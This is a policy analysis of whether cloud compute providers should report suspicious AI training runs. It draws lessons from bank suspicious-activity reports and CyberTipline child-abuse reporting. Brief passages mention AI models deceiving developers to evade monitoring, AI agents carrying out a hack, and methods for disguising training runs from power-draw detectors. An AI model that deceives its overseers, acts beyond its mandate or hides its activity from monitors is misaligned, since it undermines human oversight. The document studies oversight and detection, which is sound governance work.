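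The list does not include an explanation of why the customer seems suspicious. A provider would have to report a pharmaceutical company in Switzerland in the same way as a front for a hostile army if each trained a model of the relevant kind. The duty was therefore closer to filing a currency transaction report than a SAR, although a provider might need some judgement to decide whether a transaction "could result" in such a model.

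Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had specifically instructed Commerce to collect reports on training runs. The draft rule also relied on Executive Order 13984, from the last days of Trump's first term, but that order was about identifying foreign customers. An online archive of AI laws still labelled the rule a proposal in May 2026. The rule seems to have lapsed in practice, and there is no record of what cloud companies would have reported under it.

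The department kept a related duty for chip exporters. When it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports, in 2025, it also issued new guidance. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the guidance warned that exporters may need a license for AI training chips if they know that the resulting model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China. It also listed warning signs for companies to look for. Like a bank, an exporter must judge its customer's purpose, but it then applies for a license instead of reporting a suspicion.

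### From providers to developers

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, and to assess whether those customers intended to do so. Operators would have had to keep records and provide them to the state's attorney general on request, but would not have had to report customers on their own initiative.

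The bill also shows how hard it is to define which providers to cover. It applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example have a capacity of 2.5 × 10¹⁹, so their operator would have had no duties under the bill, even though the chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months.

The laws that followed dropped providers altogether. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act put obligations only on developers. The main proposals of 2026 have mostly done the same:

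- In June, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026). The government could block the release of a dangerous one.
- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws on risk assessment, testing, the pace of development and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.
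- Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that AI companies log every computing job, including its chip-hours, type, user, model and data, and publish how much of their computing power goes to making models more capable.
- The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on December 7, would require large developers to publish similar figures every month, with independent verification. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that it would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems.

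It makes sense to ask developers for reports, because they know far more about their training runs than their cloud providers do. The largest developers are also few and well known, so a government can find them without a cloud company's help. But a developer that wants to hide a run will not report it, and a small or foreign developer may not know that it should. Reports from cloud providers are most valuable for finding developers like these, but no prominent proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to have revived provider reporting.

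Published totals could also miss a single run. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could limit the error in a company's figures to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. For a company with a million chips like those in the example, 6% of a year's computation would be about 7.6 × 10²⁶, enough for seven runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

One recent proposal does resemble suspicious activity reporting. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes channels for developers to report "distillation attacks" to a government agency. In such an attack, somebody collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a rival model. The developer would have to decide whether a customer's questions looked like ordinary heavy use or an attempt at copying. It would report a suspicion about somebody else's training run after seeing the questions sent to its own model, but not the run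 itself.

### Safety-incident reports

California already requires reports from AI developers, and New York soon will, but these concern accidents and dangerous model behavior, not suspicious customers. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. California normally allows 15 days for a report, and New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a similar one in Illinois.

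A developer files an incident report about its own model after something has gone wrong, whereas a provider would report on a customer's training run, perhaps before the model existed. A large run that went smoothly would produce no incident report, even if its purpose was dangerous.

Even serious incidents can fall outside the definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the hack OpenAI's agents carried out that summer. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting, independent checks at every stage of training, and emergency power to shut models down. These duties would still fall on AI companies. Congress may also override the state laws. According to LawAI, the Great American Artificial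 Intelligence Act of 2026 grew out of Representative Jay Obernolte's long effort to pass a bill overriding them.

### Four kinds of trigger

The proposals for provider reports use four kinds of trigger, often in combination.

| Trigger | Example | Does the provider need judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | A customer passes a set number of operations | No |
| Identity of the customer | A customer is on a sanctions list, or has "strong links" to a country of concern | Not for a list, but yes for links |
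| Mismatch between stated and observed use | A customer says it is running a finished model but appears to be training one | Yes |
| Signs of a divided run | Several customers seem to be working on one project | Yes |

Reports triggered by a run's size are threshold reports, which software can largely generate from billing records. Checking names against a list is almost as simple, although similar names cause false matches.

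A mismatch is harder to judge. Suppose a company rents 5,000 chips to run a customer-service chatbot. The provider would expect demand to rise during the day and fall at night, but the chips run at full capacity for six weeks. The company may be secretly training a large model, or it may instead be using its chatbot to summarise a huge archive of old calls, or adapting a small model to its own products. A bank can often look for an explanation in a customer's past transactions, but a chip provider may have to ask the customer, and may be unable to verify the answer without looking at confidential data.

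Identifying a divided run takes judgement for the same reason that identifying structuring does. A rule can require a provider to add up everything that one customer uses, and reporting that total is mechanical. But deciding whether two apparently separate customers are the same requires evidence about who owns them, who pays and how their work is related. If they use different providers, neither provider may have enough evidence to suspect anything.

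### What would make a run "suspicious"?

A bank's suspicion is ultimately about crime, but training a large AI model is generally legal, so "suspicious" has no settled meaning for a training run. Egan and Heim focused on risky customers, the Commerce rule on models that could help hackers, and the export guidance on military use. The same run could be suspicious under one of these tests but not the others.

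The word "suspicious" would have a clearer meaning if some training runs were illegal. Under a cap on computing power like the one in the new California bill, a provider could look for signs that a developer was exceeding its limit. California is also considering giving itself the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, and a provider could look for violations of those limits too. Without such a law, a provider would have to guess which lawful activity the government wanted to know about, unless the government defined it with a profile or a number.

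### Smaller runs at the frontier

The simplest rule is to require reports on training runs above a compute threshold, but 10²⁶ operations is now too high. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world. According to backslashN, another Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A 10²⁶ threshold would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's new models that year.

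It might still have caught the most powerful ones. Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. But Nesov guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 achieve the same result with about a third of the operations. If so, a developer could now use a run of about 10²⁶ operations, right at the threshold, to match a model that had needed 3 × 10²⁶.

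Egan and Heim foresaw this problem and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. The revisions would have to be large. If methods improved threefold every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover that model, but also customers with much smaller projects. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 2,500 chips for 116 days and cost about $14 million. As more companies reached that level, a growing share of the reports would concern models well behind the frontier.

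A threshold that is too high also weakens the other triggers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider starts its detailed checks only when a customer approaches the threshold. If a dangerous model needs less computing power than that, the provider may never check who owns the customer or compare the customer's stated purpose with its actual use. The government could require identity checks at a much lower threshold than reports, so that providers would at least know who their medium-sized customers are.

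AI companies are considering other ways to measure progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips, so it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. However, it does not capture what a model learns in later training, and Kaplan, in his response to the proposal, argues that it has other drawbacks as a basis for limits. A compute provider also could not measure loss without access to the customer's model, because it cannot be calculated from chip-hours.

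## What happens when technology companies must report?

No cloud company has yet had to report a suspicious training run, but American online services have long had to report child sexual abuse. Each year they send more than four times as many reports as financial firms send SARs. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). An abuse image is usually much easier to recognise than money laundering, yet many of the reports are of no use to the police.

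### The duty and the path to the police

A company must file a report if it becomes aware of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service, as Pfefferkorn explains in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Since the REPORT Act passed in 2024, companies must also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, but they do not have to look for any of these. Coffren (2025), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC, pointed out that the law also does not require companies to send timely or substantive information. A bank, by contrast, must monitor its customers and explain its suspicions on a long form.

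The penalties are also lighter than for banks. Under the federal statute, a service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. For smaller services, the maximums are $600,000 and $850,000. The law gives companies some reason not to look for abuse, because a company that doesn't look will rarely know of any to report, though many large companies search anyway.

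Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a social network. The network's software computes a hash, a code that identifies the image, and finds the same code on a list of codes for known abuse images. The company removes the photograph and sends NCMEC a report, ideally with the file, the user's details and the internet address the upload came from. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and refers the report to the police there. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

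NCMEC sorts reports more than FinCEN does. It classes a report as a "referral" if the police could act on it, and as "informational" if it contains too little information or concerns an image that companies have already reported many times. American federal agencies can still see both kinds. This arrangement is close to the compromise between the Dutch and American systems for bank reports, where the clearing house ranks the reports but leaves the whole archive open.

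### How many reports can the police use?

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but 170,000 of them from companies. Just over 300 companies filed, but as with SARs, a few filers sent most of the reports, and the top five sent more than 75% of the companies' total. The number of reports also depends on how companies group what they find. It fell in 2024, and Meta (2026), which files more reports than any other company, attributes much of the fall to a new practice of combining copies of a viral image into a single report.

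More than 10% of the companies' reports in 2025, over 2.1 million, lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence took place. About half of these came from Amazon. The share that the police could not use was higher than 10%, because a report can identify the right city and still give officers no grounds to act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises a letter in which NCMEC described the problems at individual companies to the Senate.

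| Company | Reports in 2025 | What NCMEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | None was actionable |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police could not act on over 80% of those they gave feedback on |
| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% were not actionable when first filed |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% included a location, down from 35% in 2024 |

The Snapchat figure may be too high for its reports as a whole, since officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones. The figures for Meta are lower. The Washington Times (2026) reports that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports contained too little information to open an investigation. Those percentages may cover only reports of enticement and trafficking.

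NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. An officer who reviews reports in the wrong order may therefore leave a child in danger while working through reports that turn out to be of no use.

### Why police struggle to rank reports

In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory studied how reports travel from companies to the police. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms (Newser), and visited NCMEC's headquarters (HSToday). Their summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, describes the CyberTipline as enormously valuable because it leads to rescues and prosecutions. But the researchers found that officers had more reports than they could investigate and could not reliably tell which to pursue first.

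Two reports may each describe a person uploading one image, and an officer may be unable to tell from them that one person has done nothing else while the other is abusing a child at home. Many companies leave out details that would help. If a company does not state that an employee has viewed a file, the law may also prevent NCMEC from opening it, and the police may need a warrant to do so.

Viral images can also lead to reports about people who are unlikely to be abusers, because people sometimes share an abuse image as a joke or in outrage, and each copy can produce a report. The researchers proposed that companies label such images clearly, which would take little effort. Because the study relied on interviews, it is better evidence of why officers struggle than of how often each problem occurs.

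The REPORT Act made ranking reports harder by extending the duty to report from images to conversations. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Reports of enticement reached 1.4 million in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 number. NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as more realistic, since companies used to under-report the crime. But a list of fingerprints cannot identify a new conversation, and NCMEC found quality and consistency problems among nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports in these two categories.

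Some of Meta's reports concerned users who said they were adults but whom its software classified as minors. Police told Meta that the reports did not explain this classification well enough for them to obtain a subpoena or warrant. Meta responded by including users' profile texts and at least 30 messages from each conversation. A bank similarly has to explain the basis for its suspicion when it writes a SAR narrative.

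Even a good label helps only if the clearing house acts on it. Meta and NCMEC agreed on a new category for less serious sexual messages to children, which NCMEC was meant to keep out of the main police queue. In January 2026 Meta found that a coding error at NCMEC was sending these reports to the police anyway. Meta says that correcting the error cut non-CSAM reports to the American task forces on child abuse by about 45%.

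### Amazon's million false alarms

According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that most of the reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning material from the web before using it to train AI models. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* repeats this finding. On that account, the images were mostly photographs of real abuse that had ended up in training data, so the increase does not show that criminals were producing vast numbers of abuse images with AI.

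That turned out to be wrong too. In April, Amazon (2026) told the Senate that its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 images and videos behind these reports and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted the reports. NCMEC's published total for 2025 still includes the retracted reports. Without them, the CyberTipline received about 20.3 million reports that year, roughly 400,000 of them connected with AI. Only about 7,000 of those 400,000 clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to make such images with an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 133,000 were too vague to classify.

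Amazon's software produced a million false alarms without necessarily being very inaccurate, because the company scanned billions of files. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one innocent file in 1,800. But abuse images were so rare that false matches outnumbered real ones by 250 to 1. Banks face the same base-rate problem with launderers, on a smaller scale. Amazon also made the problem worse by setting its matching threshold too loosely, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

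Unlike a bank that files defensively, Amazon had not examined what it reported. It said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would contain too little information to act on. Because the reports named no suspect or place, NCMEC could not send them to a local police force. Their main effect was probably to mislead the public rather than to delay investigations.

Amazon now has people check matches from the web before it files, and gives NCMEC the web address where it found an image. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists these among the improvements at eight companies that Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, began investigating in April. In August NCMEC wrote that all eight had significantly improved their reporting. The committee gives Grassley too much credit in at least one case, because X.AI had resubmitted its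 old reports with better information before the inquiry began. But publicity may well have helped. FinCEN publishes no list of banks that file poor reports, whereas NCMEC names the companies whose reports usually lack a location. NCMEC can check whether a report includes a location without knowing how any investigation ended.

At xAI, the number of reports has not fallen as their quality has improved. xAI (2026) told the Senate that it had already filed more than 127,000 in 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025.

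### When AI developers call the police

AI developers also report some users directly to the police, mostly by choice. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a shooting discussed in *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026).

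OpenAI said that the conversations had not shown "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for calling the police. According to MobileSyrup (2026), it also defended having a high threshold, arguing that reporting too readily could distress young people and invade users' privacy.

On February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI would consider the risk imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return (the killer had opened a second account), and periodically review the thresholds at which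 its software flags a conversation.

The missed report may not be the main reason OpenAI lowered its bar for later ones, because the main change probably came before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The shooting and ministers' threat of legislation, which The Logic reported, then led to further promises and would make it very hard for OpenAI to raise the bar again.

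There is also no sign yet of large numbers of needless referrals. OpenAI made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users. The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals have increased. It also did not say how many led to arrests. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those numbers.

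OpenAI did point to a case in Brazil, where it told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI alerted the Brazilian authorities, and the farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may have saved the child's life if the farmer was serious, but if the lawyer is right, the case shows how much harm a mistaken referral can do.

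Lawmakers have not clearly responded with a duty to report. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A protocol could include calling the police, but requiring one is weaker than imposing a legal duty to report with a penalty for every failure. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general sought more in September, asking the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

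The province has also sued OpenAI in California, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Even without a reporting duty, such a lawsuit gives AI companies a reason to refer more users, much as penalties do for banks. OpenAI's human reviewers are the main check on this pressure. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) says that trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context, and investigate the most serious ones further, before the company contacts the police. This review takes far more work per case than forwarding an automatic match.

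### How abuse images differ from payments

A company can match a known abuse image because someone has already judged it illegal. NCMEC's analysts check each image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. The company does not need to know why a user has the image, since possessing it is generally a crime in itself. A payment or a training run is harder to judge because so much depends on its purpose. Conversations fall in between. OpenAI could read everything the Tumbler Ridge user wrote, but it had to guess whether the user meant it.

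Amazon had false alarms even though the files were easy to recognize, but people could correct them by looking at the million files, since nearly every case could be settled from the file alone. A bank that reviewed a million old SARs could find good explanations for some customers, but it still would not know whether most of the others had committed a crime.

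## Would reports on training runs repeat the banks' problems?

Reports on large AI training runs would probably avoid the banks' worst problem, the number of reports, as long as the duty covered only a few hundred runs a year. A small technical staff could then examine every report. But compute providers would have even less information than banks for deciding what is suspicious. Governments also tend to widen reporting duties, and if this one spread to ordinary rentals of AI chips, most of the advantage would disappear.

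### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers carry out 500 large training runs a year, two of them dangerous, and that compute providers report 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly report 5% of the others. The providers would file about 27 reports a year, and about 1 in 15 would concern a dangerous run.

Then a regulator punishes one provider for a missed report, and the others become cautious and start reporting half of all harmless runs as well as both dangerous ones. That makes about 250 reports, of which 1 in 126 is about a dangerous run.

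Alternatively, lawmakers could extend the reporting duty to a million chip rentals of every size, still with only two dangerous runs among them. At the original error rates, providers would file about 50,000 reports, of which 1 in 28,000 would correctly flag a dangerous run.

The last column of the table assumes that an expert needs 80 hours to examine a report properly and works 1,800 hours a year.

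| Situation | Reports a year | Reports that are right | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 large runs, original error rates | 27 | 1 in 15 | 1.2 |
| 500 large runs, cautious providers | 251 | 1 in 126 | 11 |
| A million rentals, original error rates | 50,000 | 1 in 28,000 | 2,200 |

The cautious providers may be doing the right thing. At the original error rates, providers miss a dangerous run about once every five years. Caution catches that run too, but it produces roughly 1,100 extra reports, which take 50 years of expert time to examine. At $300,000 per expert per year, that comes to $15 million, which is cheap if the run would have produced a model that helps people make biological weapons. A low share of correct reports is therefore not a problem in itself when the danger is grave and somebody can examine every report.

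If the government employs only two experts, however, the same caution causes them to miss most of the dangerous runs. They can examine about 45 reports a year. When providers send 27, the experts examine them all and find 90% of the dangerous runs. If providers instead send 251 that look much alike, the experts can examine only 18% of them, so they find about 18% of the dangerous runs. Even a few hundred reports can therefore create the crying-wolf problem if the office receiving them is small enough.

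Nobody knows what share of training runs are dangerous. Even if officials examined all 500 runs in a year and correctly found every one harmless, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or three dangerous runs a year, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Few providers and few customers

The main reason for optimism is that few companies would have to file reports. Outside China, most data centers that can train large models belong to a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By contrast, 11,458 institutions filed SARs in 2022. A regulator of compute providers could talk to every filer about its reports, which FinCEN cannot do.

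Egan and Heim also expected most customers to use far less computing power than the threshold and a few to use far more, which would leave providers with few borderline cases. Customers who need thousands of chips have to ask for them in advance and usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows something about them before the run begins.

This lets providers report earlier than banks, which usually report a payment after it has happened. Egan and Heim suggested that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the earlier example of a run that takes 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the customer would pass the 50% mark after 58 days, leaving officials another 58 days to ask questions.

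As at banks, the cost of filing would do little to discourage needless reports. If a careful report took $10,000 worth of an engineer's and a lawyer's time, that would be less than 0.01% of the $140 million bill for the run. But a provider has more reason to hesitate than most banks do, because it has more to lose from reporting one customer. If an inquiry halted the run, the provider would lose about $1.2 million a day in rent, and perhaps the customer as well.

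A new duty might therefore produce too few reports at first, as the BSA did. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce its reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### Detecting training is easier than detecting danger

A compute provider may soon be able to tell quite reliably whether a customer is training a model. In a large training run, the chips repeat the same cycle of work, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center's electricity use. Its method tracks this rhythm as it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

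They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of runs. In small-scale training, hiding the rhythm this way also required 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model.

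These are good results, especially since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published false-positive rate for this kind of detection as recently as April. But they come from a simulation, and the method shows only that training is under way. That would help expose a customer who claims to be running a finished model, but it would not help a provider pick out the two dangerous runs among 500 whose owners admit to training.

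A detector can also over-report when no one fears a penalty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested two classifiers published by other researchers, Gargiulo and Kulp. One had learned from examples of deliberate evasion as well as ordinary work. At its default setting, it caught all three test runs in which training was hidden alongside declared work, but it also classed every recording of "prefill" as training. Prefill is the stage at which a finished model processes a user's prompt, so a provider that relied on this classifier might have reported every customer with a chatbot.

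The classifier was tested on recordings of different workloads than those it had learned from, so it might do better on familiar ones. But a provider will constantly get new customers whose workloads the classifier did not learn from. The paper's own method compares a chip's electric current with recordings of the work the customer has declared, so it needs no examples of training runs. Unfamiliar work is still a problem for this method, because somebody must first record each kind of honest work.

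Even a simple count of a customer's operations can overstate the size of its training runs. Egan and Heim note that developers make many trial runs and adjustments, so a project may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run. A customer whose final run takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore use up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ in total. The provider would see the customer pass the 10²⁶ threshold although no single run came close to it.

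Cloud companies would have a much clearer signal of what to report if the law banned certain runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for giving governments the means to pause AI development, would have these companies report suspicious activity and unauthorized requests. Under a pause, a company could often decide whether to report a request by checking whether the customer had permission. The plan describes customer checks for AI computing as "a natural extension" of their success in finance. That is a fair argument for verifying identities, but the banks' record gives much less support for the plan's reporting requirement.

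### No known cases to learn from

Banks have learned some signs of laundering from decades of convictions, though they seldom hear what became of their own reports. Compute providers would have no comparable record to learn from because, as far as is publicly known, nobody has yet caught a cloud customer secretly training a dangerous model. Egan and Heim's warning signs, such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, are sensible guesses borrowed from finance and export control, but nobody knows how many dangerous developers would show them or how many harmless ones do.

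Real cases would also accumulate slowly. If there were two dangerous runs a year, providers would encounter only ten in five years, and they would learn about any they had missed only if somebody else discovered them.

A regulator could partly solve this problem by testing providers. Its staff could pose as customers, rent chips under a false description and see whether the provider noticed. Renting 250 chips for a week at $2 an hour each would cost $84,000, so 20 such tests would cost about $1.7 million. If providers flagged 18 of the 20, their true detection rate for runs of this kind would probably lie between 68% and 99%. The range is wide, but banks have no equivalent figure. However, officials can only test for deceptions they have thought of, and small disguised runs may be easier or harder to spot than large ones.

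### How the duty could spread

In finance, the number of firms that must report has grown steadily. Kutler (2024) describes "a widening circle of financial and non-financial entities" that now file. There was often good reason to add them, since criminals who find banks too watchful can turn to businesses that don't have to report. Customers of compute providers could likewise turn to small providers if these were exempt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several others, or among several countries. Lawmakers would therefore have a sound reason to include small providers.

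US export controls on chips already extend to renting them. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bureau narrowed that exemption on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if it knows the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. A data center that takes on such customers later also needs a license.

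The threshold for "significant" is low compared with earlier proposals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. At the efficiency assumed earlier, they would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

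The rule requires licenses, not reports, and covers only customers from particular countries, so it won't overwhelm anyone with paperwork. But it shows how far below the largest runs a government may set a threshold when it worries about a particular group of customers. Thresholds based on operations may also need to fall as training methods become more efficient, as Egan and Heim note.

If the threshold falls far enough to reach the large group of ordinary customers, Egan and Heim's division of customers into two groups would be of little help. Providers would have to be much more accurate. To keep wrongful reports at 25 a year with a million rentals, they could wrongly flag only one harmless rental in 40,000, compared with one in 20 in the original example. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which Kimpson and colleagues achieved over a full day in simulation, would produce 1,000 wrongful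 reports.

### Developers that own their chips

The example also assumes that someone other than the developer can report each run. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at, or in partnership with, the largest owners of data centers. Some of these companies develop models themselves, and some have close ties to another developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. A provider with such ties may know a lot about the customer's plans, but it also has a strong interest in their success.

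Suppose that 300 of the 500 runs take place on the developers' own chips, with the same share of dangerous runs as the rest, and that these developers never report themselves. Independent cloud companies would still report 90% of the dangerous runs they could see, but only 36% of all dangerous runs. Even if they detected and reported every dangerous run they could see, that figure would rise only to 40%.

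Outside inspectors embedded in an AI company could learn far more than a cloud provider, because they could look at the model as well as the chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations in the company, where they would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. But Anthropic is inviting them in voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide would not invite them. For developers that own their chips, a legal right of inspection would be more useful than a duty to file reports.

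### Would heavy penalties backfire?

Takáts concluded that fines for failing to report money laundering should fall as the harm from laundering grows. A more alarmed government discovers more unreported cases, and an unchanged fine can then push firms into reporting everything. A government that feared catastrophe from a single training run would be tempted to do the opposite and set enormous penalties for failing to report one.

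The worked example shows how this might happen with training runs. Suppose monitoring costs providers $2,000 a run, a report costs $10,000, and every missed dangerous run eventually comes to light. Monitoring all 500 runs and filing 27 reports costs about $1.27 million a year and avoids 1.8 fines, so monitoring is worthwhile only if a fine is at least about $700,000. About 1 in 2,370 of the runs that look harmless is dangerous, so a provider will report even those runs once the fine exceeds about $24 million.

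If only a tenth of the misses were discovered, both limits would be ten times higher. Useful fines would range from about $7 million to $237 million, so a fine of $50 million would work well. If the government then became more alarmed, investigated harder and found half of the misses, the upper limit would drop to about $47 million, and the same fine would lead providers to report all 500 runs.

The problem may be worse than in banking in one respect. Laundering that nobody investigates usually stays hidden, but a disaster would lead investigators back to the training run even if the government had never looked for it. Victims would probably also sue the provider, and for more if the disaster was worse. The penalty a provider expects could therefore rise with the harm, even if lawmakers set modest fines.

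However, Takáts also found that the highest useful fine rises when the crime is rarer, because staying silent about an innocent-looking case is then less risky. If one run in 5,000 were dangerous instead of one in 250, the upper limit would rise from $24 million to about $475 million. The danger's rarity therefore allows higher fines even though its gravity is a reason for lower ones, and nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which matters more.

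Several of Takáts's assumptions also fit training runs poorly. His model assumes that the government sees only whether a report exists, but officials who received 27 reports a year could read each one closely and question the provider. They would notice if a provider had no real grounds for suspicion. The assumption would be realistic if they received 50,000 reports a year.

Takáts also assumes that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew. A compute provider's evidence is mostly machine records that it can keep, such as chip-hours, network layout and power use. A regulator could check these records later to see whether the provider had ignored a plain warning, rather than having to judge the provider by how the run turned out. That removes one of the main reasons fines distort reporting in the model.

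Finally, the argument for moderate fines applies to honest mistakes, not to a developer that conceals its own run or a provider that fails to report one to protect a $140 million contract. Egan and Heim similarly wanted "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance" and coaching for providers that were trying to comply.

The result therefore does not show that heavy penalties would make reports on training runs useless. But it is a good reason not to assume that a more serious danger calls for a larger fine, especially if the office that receives the reports is small.

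### Design choices and what they cost

Because large runs are few, a government could require a report on every run above a threshold and have its own staff judge which ones are a concern. Providers could not file defensively, since they would have to report all 500 runs anyway. Takáts notes that such a rule is also easier to enforce, because officials can check afterwards whether a firm should have filed. If a first look at each report took eight hours, two or three people could handle all 500. The same approach produces over 20 million CTRs a year, most of which nobody opens.

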